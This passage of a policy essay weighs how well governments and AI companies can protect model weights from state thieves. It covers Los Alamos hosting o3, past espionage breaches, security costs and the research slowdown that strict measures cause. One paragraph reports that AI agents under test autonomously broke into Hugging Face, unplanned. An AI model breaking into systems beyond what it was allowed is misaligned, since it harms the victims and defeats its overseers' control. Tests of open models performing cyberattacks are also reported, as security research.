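OpenAI has already put one of its models inside a government site with most of the protections in the table. In January 2025 it agreed to install a reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. That May, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security, carrying the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases, according to Joshua Keating's Vox report *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*.

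Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), first published that month, says that the computer was moving to a classified network at the time. Keating writes that scientists first used the model for many kinds of research, and that the move to a secure network for weapons work came in August. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed on 28 August that o3 was running on the classified system, where it serves researchers from Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories. The government owns the site, but a private contractor, Triad National Security, manages it. Nevo has a similar division of labour in mind for his SL5 data centre.

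The installation is good evidence that a company can deliver a finished model without sending it over a network, and that people can use it inside a closed system. Keating was told that demand was overwhelming from the start. Users type questions at their own desks, much as the public does, although the computer is not connected to the internet.

OpenAI was already selling access to o3 from commercial servers when it put a copy at Los Alamos, so the nuclear laboratory's security did not necessarily make the model harder to steal. A spy could attack whichever copy had the weakest protection. A government site protects a model's weights only if every other copy is equally secure.

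Developing a model at Los Alamos would be different from running a finished one there. The lab's Venado supercomputer has 2,560 chips of the kind that does most AI work, while xAI had built a cluster of about 100,000 comparable chips by 2024, roughly 40 times as many. Researchers developing a model also constantly bring in new data and code, try out many versions and discuss results with colleagues. OpenAI had to deliver one finished file to Los Alamos and would have to deliver another for each later model.

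According to Keating, moving even a finished model's computer onto a secure network cut off a number of scientific projects, and this was a major reason for the laboratory's plan to add two more supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less secret science. A developer that moved its research into such a site would face the same disruption to its daily experiments.

Aric Hagberg, who heads the computational sciences division at Los Alamos, told Keating that in this field "we find ourselves not in a leadership role". The laboratory supplied the guards, the isolated network and the cleared users, and OpenAI supplied the model.

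## Whether governments resist state attackers better than companies do

Two of the attacks that both Aschenbrenner and Brundage cite, the theft of US clearance files and the sabotage of Iran's uranium plant at Natanz, were against governments. These attacks are some evidence against the belief that governments keep secrets better than companies do, which is part of the case for state protection.

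### Eight successful operations

Investigators blame foreign states for all the operations below except the theft from the CIA, which an employee carried out.

| Operation | Who was defending | What the attacker took or damaged | How long it went unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz enrichment plant, to 2010 | The Iranian government | Took nothing; damaged an estimated 1,000 centrifuges | At least a year |
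| Office of Personnel Management, 2014–15 | The US government's personnel agency | Background-check files on about 21.5 million people | About 11 months |
| CIA hacking tools, 2016–17 | The CIA | Between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of secret files | About a year |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Nine US agencies and about 100 companies | Emails and internal documents | About nine months |
| Microsoft signing key, 2023 | Microsoft, which ran email for government customers | About 60,000 State Department emails, among others | About a month |
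| Microsoft executives' email, 2023–24 | Microsoft | Emails of senior leaders, security staff and lawyers | About seven weeks |
| One state's Army National Guard, 2024 | US military staff | Network plans and administrators' login details | About nine months |
| F5, disclosed in 2025 | F5, a maker of network equipment | Source code and details of unrepaired flaws | A year or more, by press accounts |

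Governments do no better than companies against state attackers. Microsoft found the spies in its executives' email after about seven weeks, faster than any government in the table found an intruder in its own systems. But in the signing key case, the State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, partly because it had paid for more detailed logs. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, blamed that intrusion on a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft. When the board published its report in 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the attackers had obtained the key.

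SolarWinds is the closest thing to a fair comparison because the same operation hit both government agencies and companies. Russian spies tampered with a widely used program, then broke further into the targets that interested them. Neither the victims nor the NSA noticed for about nine months, until FireEye, a private security company, found that it had been hacked and uncovered the operation.

Several of the government failures came from inattention, like those that the Harrises' sources described at OpenAI. The inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management had warned about weak security for years, and the attackers were already inside when he advised the agency in late 2014 to consider shutting some systems down. A CIA task force found that the unit whose tools leaked had put building cyber weapons ahead of protecting its own systems. The CIA learned of the loss when WikiLeaks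 began publishing the files, and the task force wrote that the agency might still not have known if the thief had quietly given them to a foreign state.

The CIA case is the most relevant to a developer considering a government site. The personnel files and the State Department's emails were on unclassified networks, so those thefts are weak evidence about how well a state would protect a secret AI model. The CIA kept its tools on an isolated network, and the people who used them held Top Secret clearances. One of them still took files that may have totalled 17 times the size of a 2-terabyte model. The unit had no effective controls on portable drives, whereas RAND's SL5 would stop even authorised staff from carrying much data out.

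### Secrets that have lasted

As far as anyone knows, no one has ever stolen a working nuclear weapon, even though armed forces must keep them ready for use. Brundage offers this as proof that security can succeed, and says that protecting the weapons took billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years of work.

Model weights are information, and governments have protected nuclear information much less well than warheads, which are physical objects whose owners would notice a theft. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos during the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviet Union a description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. He confessed in January 1950, a few months after the Soviet Union had tested a close copy. The Manhattan Project is the usual model for a state-run AI project, and it lost its main secret to a spy despite having a secret location, military guards and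 a large security staff.

Private companies guard some long-lived secrets too. Certificate authorities, most of which are companies, vouch for the identity of websites, and encrypted web traffic depends on their root keys. Brundage compares model weights to these keys, among others, and thinks a stolen key could be worth billions of dollars.

A failure at the Indian certificate authority eMudhra in 2026 is a partial counterexample. Financial Express' *From a Python bug to global security scare* (2026) explains that a faulty script had weakened eight intermediate keys, which rank below root keys but can still certify websites. An independent researcher worked out their values, the smallest of which was 4. According to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*, the certificates had been public for about 18 months and had passed two rounds of audits, because industry rules did not require anyone to test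 key strength. eMudhra found no sign of misuse, though Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* notes that nobody can rule it out.

Nobody stole a root key, so the case doesn't refute Brundage's example. But it should worry anyone who expects outside auditors to vouch for a developer's security, as the White House accord relies on them to do for internal controls. A developer whose model was stolen would also find it harder to recover than eMudhra did, because nobody can block a model that runs on the thief's own computers. Google and Mozilla blocked the weak keys on the day the researcher reported them.

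### Why a list of thefts cannot settle the question

Judging whether governments or companies defend better requires knowing what share of attacks succeed. If spies tried to break into an agency 800 times and succeeded eight times, the agency stopped 99 per cent of the attempts. A company that stopped 18 out of 20 attempts did worse, at 90 per cent, but a list of thefts would show four times as many at the agency. Governments and companies don't publish the number of attempts against them, and they don't know about all of them.

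The CIA is also a more valuable target than a maker of network equipment, so foreign intelligence services will put more effort into attacking it. An agency's worse record may therefore only mean that it faced stronger attackers. If leading AI models become as valuable to states as Aschenbrenner expects, developers will face the attackers that agencies face now, and the record of ordinary companies will overstate how well developers can keep them out.

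The rules on reporting are also uneven. Since December 2023, companies listed on US stock exchanges have had to disclose a breach within four business days of judging it material, though the Justice Department may allow a delay, as it did for F5. Unlisted companies have no such duty to investors. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 about the intrusion into its messaging system but did not tell the public, and the *New York Times* revealed it the following year.

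Even a company that wants to report a breach may need months to confirm it. An outsider began reading a business database at DigiCert, another certificate authority, on 27 June 2026, but the company did not confirm this until 19 October. The system had been exposed since February 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Certificate authority DigiCert reports data breach involving business customer info*).

### What is known about theft from AI developers

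The *International AI Safety Report* is a scientific assessment that more than 30 countries and international organisations help to guide. In its second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND's count of one or two irreversible leaks is consistent with this, because a model can leak without a break-in. In 2023, for example, somebody posted Meta's first Llama model online after the company shared it with approved researchers.

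The incident since then that comes closest to a confirmed theft happened at Fireworks AI, a US company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that somebody had misused its internal credentials. On 9 November it disclosed that the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A Taiwanese news report, 林's *警惕AI資安風險* (2026), describes the incomplete models as weights and adds that Fireworks had at first detected no unauthorised access to customers' models.

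The Fireworks breach doesn't show that a state has taken a leading developer's best model, because the intruders were criminals and the models belonged to customers of a hosting company. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks linked the attack to a wave of crimes in which hackers hijack companies' access to AI models and resell it. Victims have been billed more than $100,000 in a day. Such criminals want to use a model, which they can do without copying its weights.

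Fireworks took about a month to find out that intruders had reached models, so its first statement is a reason to treat any claim of "no evidence of theft" with caution. Several of the thefts in the table stayed hidden for nine months or more, so a theft of weights in early 2026 could easily still be unknown in November. The law does little to reveal such thefts. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report the theft of weights to the state only if it leads to death or injury.

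Harris and Harris's sources said that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, but nobody has publicly confirmed this. If the sources are right, developers have already failed to keep state attackers out. Otherwise, developers may have succeeded, or the strongest attackers may not have tried yet. The public record is consistent with all three possibilities.

### The case that nobody can hold out

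Some of RAND's interviewees believed that no defence would seriously obstruct an OC5 operation, and they have a stronger argument than the list of past failures. A developer has to keep using its model, so it cannot simply lock the weights away, and the attacker has years to look for the weakest copy, employee or supplier. The measures most likely to stop such an attacker, such as total isolation and parts from fully trusted suppliers, would also stop most of the developer's work, so its managers will probably approve weaker measures and describe them as equivalent. A government project would use the same commercial chips, need foreign scientists just as much and be in just as much of a hurry, so on this view state help may delay a theft but won't prevent it.

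People who accept this argument can turn to deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that if one state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. The rivals might first covertly disrupt its training runs and, if that failed, attack its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think the leading powers are already roughly in this position. They want governments to make it more stable by stating how they would respond and by building data centres far from cities. They still want strong protection for weights against terrorists and other rogue groups.

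The threat of sabotage may discourage a state from racing ahead, but it does little to prevent theft. Destroying the original data centre does not remove a copy of the weights that a rival has already stolen. Deterrence by sabotage also depends on states knowing how far their rivals have got, and they would learn much of that by spying. If a developer reached SL5, rival states would be less sure of what it was doing, and a nervous rival might attack sooner.

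Another option is to assume that thieves will succeed and prepare for the harm. Bengio and colleagues describe ways to make societies more resilient, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA to stop people from making biological weapons, and keeping offline backups to recover from cyberattacks. These would help whether a dangerous model was stolen, leaked or published on purpose. But there is little evidence about how well most of them work against AI, and funding is small. The UK AI Security Institute awarded up to £4 million in grants for such work, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024.

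Some people would go further and not build models they cannot protect. This is the only option that removes the target, but a company or country that did this alone would leave development to rivals with weaker security.

The best reply to the pessimists is that delaying a theft is valuable. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models. If that gap holds, a thief who needs a year to steal a model will end up with little more than anyone can download for free. This argument is weaker for a model that a developer keeps for internal use, which may be much further ahead. It also fails if the thief stays inside the network and takes each new model as it appears.

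The record doesn't prove the pessimists right either, because the victims in the table had ordinary corporate or government security, often badly run, and no one has yet tested an SL5 site against an OC5 attacker.

### AI as attacker and defender

AI systems that find and exploit software flaws could make the problem worse, because they give weaker groups skills that once took years to acquire. Most attackers cannot get a leading model with its safeguards off, so open models may matter more. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese firm Z.AI, completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the company Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models.

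Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports on a test published on 23 November by the Israeli company A Security. Two Chinese open models matched or beat five commercial models from Google, OpenAI and xAI at confirming flaws planted in specially built web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 13 of the 14 flaws (93 per cent) in every run, at $0.81 per flaw, compared with $9.54 for the cheapest commercial model. The researchers gave every model the same 100 leads and left the cost of finding them out of the totals, so a complete attack would cost more. A Security sells AI security tools, and its test involved web applications, not a guarded data centre.

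These results suggest that a criminal group could soon have some of the software skills that RAND attributed only to state agencies. They do not suggest that it could mount an OC5 operation, because an AI model does not supply recruited insiders or an agency's long-established access. The more immediate effect may be an increase in the number of capable attackers. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is about 33 per cent. Developers may therefore need SL4 sooner, regardless of which states are interested in them.

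The same tools would help both states and defenders. Bengio and colleagues write that Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. They also mention research on using AI to rewrite old, unsafe code. But they conclude that nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more, because a tool that finds flaws helps both.

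AI developers have an advantage over other defenders because they can use their strongest models to find flaws in their own software before anyone else has those models. If the models became good enough at this, they might partly replace the mock attacks that Nevo wants from the NSA, and so reduce one kind of dependence on government. The advantage is smaller for chips and other hardware, which take years to redesign, and it helps little against an employee who misuses legitimate access.

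In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its co-founder said publicly that the attack was autonomous, according to DW. Hugging Face says in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruders reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and that it detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. OpenAI had not planned the break-in, so a developer also has to protect its weights from the agents it runs. Background checks and clearances don't protect against agents, and government agencies probably have less experience with this threat than developers do.

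## What top-level security would cost, and who would pay

A developer that tried to reach SL5 would spend money on buildings, guards and special hardware. It would also do research more slowly and lose some of its staff. Taxpayers or customers could pay for the buildings, guards and hardware, but money can't recover lost months or researchers who have left for rivals. Most published figures for these costs are rough, and the two best-known estimates of the research slowdown are guesses.

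### Money

Nobody has built an SL5 data centre, so any price for one is a projection. Nevo expects full-scale government sites to cost tens of billions of dollars, but much of that would probably pay for chips, power and buildings that developers need anyway. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates from equipment and electricity prices that an ordinary one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year. If security added 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would cost another $850 million a year.

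The cost of confidential computing is easier to estimate. NVIDIA claims in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* that its chips keep 98 per cent of their performance with the protection on. On Epoch AI's figures, losing the other 2 per cent would cost about $170 million a year at a gigawatt site. NVIDIA sells the chips, so it has a reason to report its best results, but tests that found a loss of less than 7 per cent roughly support its claim. A 7 per cent loss would cost about $600 million a year, and the chips still fall short of what SL5 requires.

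Delay could cost more than hardware. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5 per cent of its value. If losses scaled with size, a gigawatt site would lose over $5 billion. Developers can avoid some of that loss by planning early. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only option.

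The technology may be less of an obstacle than in 2024, when RAND thought SL5 was impossible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 site that only runs finished models, which RAND believes developers could build now with proven technology. Some links would be physically limited to carrying data in one direction, and engineers would check the most critical parts with mathematical proofs. But the software would be fixed, the connections limited and access to the building restricted. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would suit research poorly, because research depends on constantly changing the software.

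### Slower research

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner supposes that security measures slow a lab by 10 per cent, to show that a company might refuse a slowdown that the country should want it to accept. Brundage supposes a slowdown of "say, 50%" as an example of what no company could accept. Neither figure is a measurement, and each suits its author's argument, since Aschenbrenner wants strict security soon and Brundage is explaining why companies hold back.

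Brundage adds that most individual measures slow a company much less than that, and that the serious disruption would come from adopting them all at once. He also thinks the loss could be unlimited, because AI research depends on conversation and easy access, and extreme secrecy could destroy the lead it was supposed to protect.

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues gives a better idea of where researchers would lose time. Those who only send requests to a model could work from secure offices, even in San Francisco. The ban on experimenting with code inside the weight enclaves would be much harder on people who work directly on the weights, including interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model. Someone who now tries 20 small variations in an afternoon might have to wait for approval of each one. Interpretability is largely safety research, so strict security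 could slow some safety work more than work on making models stronger.

Other delays would affect everyone at such a site. A repair technician without the highest level of vetting would need a fully vetted escort throughout the visit, and someone would have to log everything the technician did. Training one model at several sites might still be possible if couriers carried encrypted disks between them every day, but Thiergart and colleagues call this speculative.

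Protecting algorithmic insights would interfere even more with ordinary work, because the secrets are in people's heads and conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the measures that a company would probably need at its two highest levels:

| Part of working life | Level 4, for most standard state operations | Level 5, for most top-priority operations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of work | Remote work only from approved fixed locations; shielded rooms without wireless internet | No remote work on protected insights; isolated, hardened sites, with living quarters |
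| Travel and private life | Strict rules on foreign travel; staff report relationships and submit publications for review | Tighter travel restrictions |
| Sharing ideas | Encryption separates research groups; the most sensitive insights need two people present | Nobody works in more than one of the most secret groups |
| Vetting | Surveillance for insider threats; searches on leaving secure rooms | A government clearance, or an equivalent check, for certain insights |
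| Buying equipment | Independent checks on hardware suppliers | Separate suppliers for different groups |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues link government help most clearly to vetting at the government's standard and to the hardened sites, which may need official accreditation and coordination. A company could impose most of the other rules itself if its staff accepted them. The ban on working in more than one group would limit what a planted spy could learn, but it would be especially hard on AI researchers, who often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

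The experts disagreed about whether such measures are worthwhile, though in general neither side denied that strong security was needed or that it would be expensive. Experts from the intelligence world mostly thought shielded rooms were essential, while some from commercial cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money. The intelligence experts may have seen classified evidence, but they are also used to organisations that don't have to race competitors to release a product.

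Anthropic's tests of how much isolation reduces productivity could produce a better number than either of the guesses, if the company published the results. But Anthropic has given up a promise because it cost too much, so it has some interest in finding a high cost.

### Lost staff

Brundage objects to clearances for all staff on the grounds that too many essential people are not US citizens, but nobody has published a count of how many people a citizenship rule would exclude from the leading labs. A source for Harris and Harris estimated that well over half of the staff in his field were foreign-born. That figure overstates the problem a little, because some of them have become citizens and could apply for clearances.

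The excluded researchers might also strengthen a competitor. According to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and a growing number stay there to work. If American labs excluded Chinese citizens, more of these researchers would probably stay in China or return there. Some would take algorithmic insights with them, which a clearance rule could not prevent.

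This is a strong objection to clearances for everyone, but a weaker one to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would require a clearance, or an equivalent check, only for access to particular insights. Thiergart and colleagues propose private vetting, so officials would not decide whom a lab could employ. If Aschenbrenner is right that only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough, a lab might put only a small part of its staff through the strictest vetting, though it would still have a problem if the method's inventor could not pass.

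Citizens might leave too. Few AI researchers took their jobs expecting to live on site, ask permission to travel and stop talking to colleagues in other groups. Brundage fears that they would move to a less strict competitor. A rule that applied to every American lab would prevent this within the United States, but some would still move abroad or to another industry.

### How much of a lead a slowdown uses up

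A slowdown is easiest to compare with a lead when both are measured in months. If security reduces a developer's speed by a fraction *s* for *T* months while its rivals continue at their old speed, the developer loses *s* × *T* months of its lead. Over a year, it would lose 1.2 months from a 10 per cent slowdown and six months from a 50 per cent slowdown.

80,000 Hours reports that in late 2026 China's best models scored about as well on dozens of tests as American models had six and a half months earlier. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has put the American lead at six to nine months. With the lower figure from 80,000 Hours, the arithmetic works out as follows:

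| Slowdown | Lead lost in six months | Lead lost in one year | Lead lost in two years | Time until a 6.5-month lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.6 months | 1.2 months | 2.4 months | About five and a half years |
| 25 per cent | 1.5 months | 3 months | 6 months | Just over two years |
| 50 per cent | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 13 months |

If Aschenbrenner's guess is right, the United States could keep strict security in place for several years before losing its lead. Under Brundage's guess of 50 per cent, almost the whole lead would be gone after one year. The difference between these guesses matters far more than whether the lead is six months or nine.

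The length of a slowdown matters as much as its severity, which is a good reason to prepare early. If the SL5 Task Force reaches its goal of a six-month switch to SL5, a lab could work normally until it had a model dangerous enough to justify the slowdown. Aschenbrenner thinks the government will eventually demand a crackdown anyway, and that labs starting from nothing would slow down much more than labs that had tightened security gradually. By the formula, a lab would lose 3.6 months of lead from a 10 per cent slowdown lasting three years, compared with 4.5 months from a 50 per cent slowdown lasting nine months.

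The formula probably overstates some losses. Progress also comes from larger computers, and security rules would slow this kind of progress mainly by delaying new buildings. Chinese developers also depend partly on American ones. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that China should be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, and an Institute for Progress estimate that distillation closes roughly half of the gap. If so, slower progress in America would leave Chinese companies with less to copy, which would slow them somewhat too. But the formula could understate the loss if AI models do more and more of the research, because a delay would also postpone the faster research that better models make possible.

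It also ignores the purpose of the security, which is to stop someone from stealing the lead. Aschenbrenner argues that progress at 90 per cent of full speed, with the results kept secret, is better than an edge of zero because spies have taken everything. That is true if the choice is between losing everything and losing nothing, but a real lab would be choosing between two levels of risk. Suppose a theft would wipe out the lead, and strong security reduced its probability from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, roughly the change that Aschenbrenner's unnamed expert expected from a government project. The lead a country could expect to keep is the chance of no theft multiplied by the lead that remains after the slowdown:

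- With no extra security: 0.5 × 6.5, or about 3.3 months.
- With strong security and a 10 per cent slowdown for a year: 0.9 × 5.3, or about 4.8 months.
- With strong security and a 50 per cent slowdown for a year: 0.9 × 0.5, or about half a month.

In this example, extra security is worth having if it slows research by less than about 24 per cent over the year. If the risk of theft were only 20 per cent, the country could expect to keep 5.2 months without extra security, and even the 10 per cent slowdown would outweigh the benefit. So people who agree about the slowdown can still disagree about SL5 if they differ on how likely a theft is.

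However, a theft might not wipe out the lead for long. 80,000 Hours says the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. American labs could use it to pull ahead again, unless the thief kept taking each new model. A government might also care about more than the lead, and accept a smaller one to keep a dangerous model away from terrorists.

### Why no company wants to go first

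A company has much less time to lose than a country. In early 2025 Brundage thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its nearest competitor. A lab with a three-month lead would lose it in two and a half years if it slowed itself by 10 per cent and its rivals did not, or in six months if it slowed itself by 50 per cent. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons. Each lab would like all of them to be secure, but none gains by being the only one that slows down.

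Fear of theft does not fully correct this. Brundage points out that the public might never learn of a theft, so national security would suffer but the company would not. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) add in a RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, that a lab may hesitate to invest in security if it believes its competitors aren't doing so. If a foreign state can steal a similar model from a careless rival, the careful lab's effort does little for the country.

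If a rule bound every American lab, they would all slow down by the same 10 or 50 per cent, and none could win customers by being careless about security. That would address most of a company's reasons for waiting, including much of Anthropic's explanation for giving up its promise. But the rule would do nothing about the six and a half months. If American labs all slowed down by 50 per cent for a year and Chinese ones didn't, the United States would lose as much of its lead as if a single dominant lab had slowed down alone. Mitch and colleagues also warn that strict American rules could help competitors in China and elsewhere that face no similar rules.

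Governments could reduce that loss by agreeing on common rules, but each would have to trust that the other's labs were following them. The United States could also reduce it by slowing its rivals, for example by enforcing its chip controls better. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese companies rent top American chips in data centres abroad, which US rules allow. Closing that route might give American labs more time to improve their security. Sacks said that "every month counts", yet as Trump's adviser he also pushed to loosen restrictions on NVIDIA's sales abroad.

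### Ways of sharing the cost

Mitch and colleagues reviewed seven American systems of security rules to learn how other industries have dealt with underinvestment in security. The systems cover fields such as nuclear power, chemical plants, the electricity grid, health records and payment cards. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They found that these systems either punish neglect through fines and publicity or make compliance profitable, for example by reserving government contracts for companies that comply.

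They then sketched four approaches for AI. They rate compulsory government standards highest for security but most burdensome for industry. They place a scheme that authorises developers to sell to the government in the middle on both. Certification by an industry body would burden companies little but probably set a lower standard. Voluntary cooperation, in which labs could use government testers and vetting programmes, does least for security and burdens industry least. These ratings are judgements, and the researchers could not say which system works best because there is too little public data on how secure the companies under each one are.

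Their four approaches do not include subsidies or state-run sites, which Brundage and Nevo propose. The main options share the costs differently:

| Arrangement | Who pays the money | Who slows down | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory standards | Developers, and customers through higher prices | Every developer the law covers | Foreign rivals escape |
| Subsidies for secure technology | Taxpayers | Only developers that adopt it | Nobody has to use it |
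| Conditions on government contracts | Developers, who may recover some of it from the government | Developers that want the contracts | A developer can turn the work down |
| Industry certificates | Developers | Members of the scheme | Members may prefer easy standards |
| State-run sites | Taxpayers | Developers that move in | The state controls access |

The record of compulsory rules is mixed. The electricity industry relied on voluntary standards, which some companies did not fully follow, until Congress made them enforceable in 2005. The Pentagon let its contractors certify their own cybersecurity, but a 2019 audit found that some lacked basics such as a second login step. The Pentagon now requires many of them to pass outside assessments. The health department oversees more than a million organisations, but its investigative staff shrank by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023 while complaints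 rose. The law behind the chemical plant standards expired in 2023, so the agency in charge can no longer enforce them.

An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to check, but checking each would be much harder. Few people could tell whether a lab would withstand an OC5 operation, and the NSA and others already employ most of them. Mitch and colleagues propose that compulsory standards include break-in tests by the government, which would help. They also recommend matching the rules to the risk, so that small companies don't face costs that only the largest can afford. That would fit Brundage's wish to protect only a few models.

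Subsidies work best for one-time costs and costs that many companies can share. If the government paid to develop a tamper-resistant chip, every lab could buy it instead of developing its own. Brundage also thinks that experience can make security cheaper and sometimes more convenient, as when companies replaced many passwords with a single sign-on. But subsidies cannot make up for the time researchers lose waiting for approval.

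Government contracts at their current size would cover little of the cost. A defence contractor can often include its security spending in the price it charges the Pentagon, because the Pentagon is its main customer. Anthropic's $200 million contract would have paid for less than three months of the illustrative $850 million annual security bill. To cover the whole bill, the government would have to become a much larger customer, and the developer would then find it harder to refuse the government's terms.

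In a state-run site, taxpayers would pay for the building and guards, but the developer would still work more slowly and might lose staff. Based on RAND's design, a limited first version could be a government-funded site that runs a few finished models for the government's own use, while developers continue their research elsewhere. This would avoid most of the slowdown but leave the model copies in the developers' own research centres as exposed as before.
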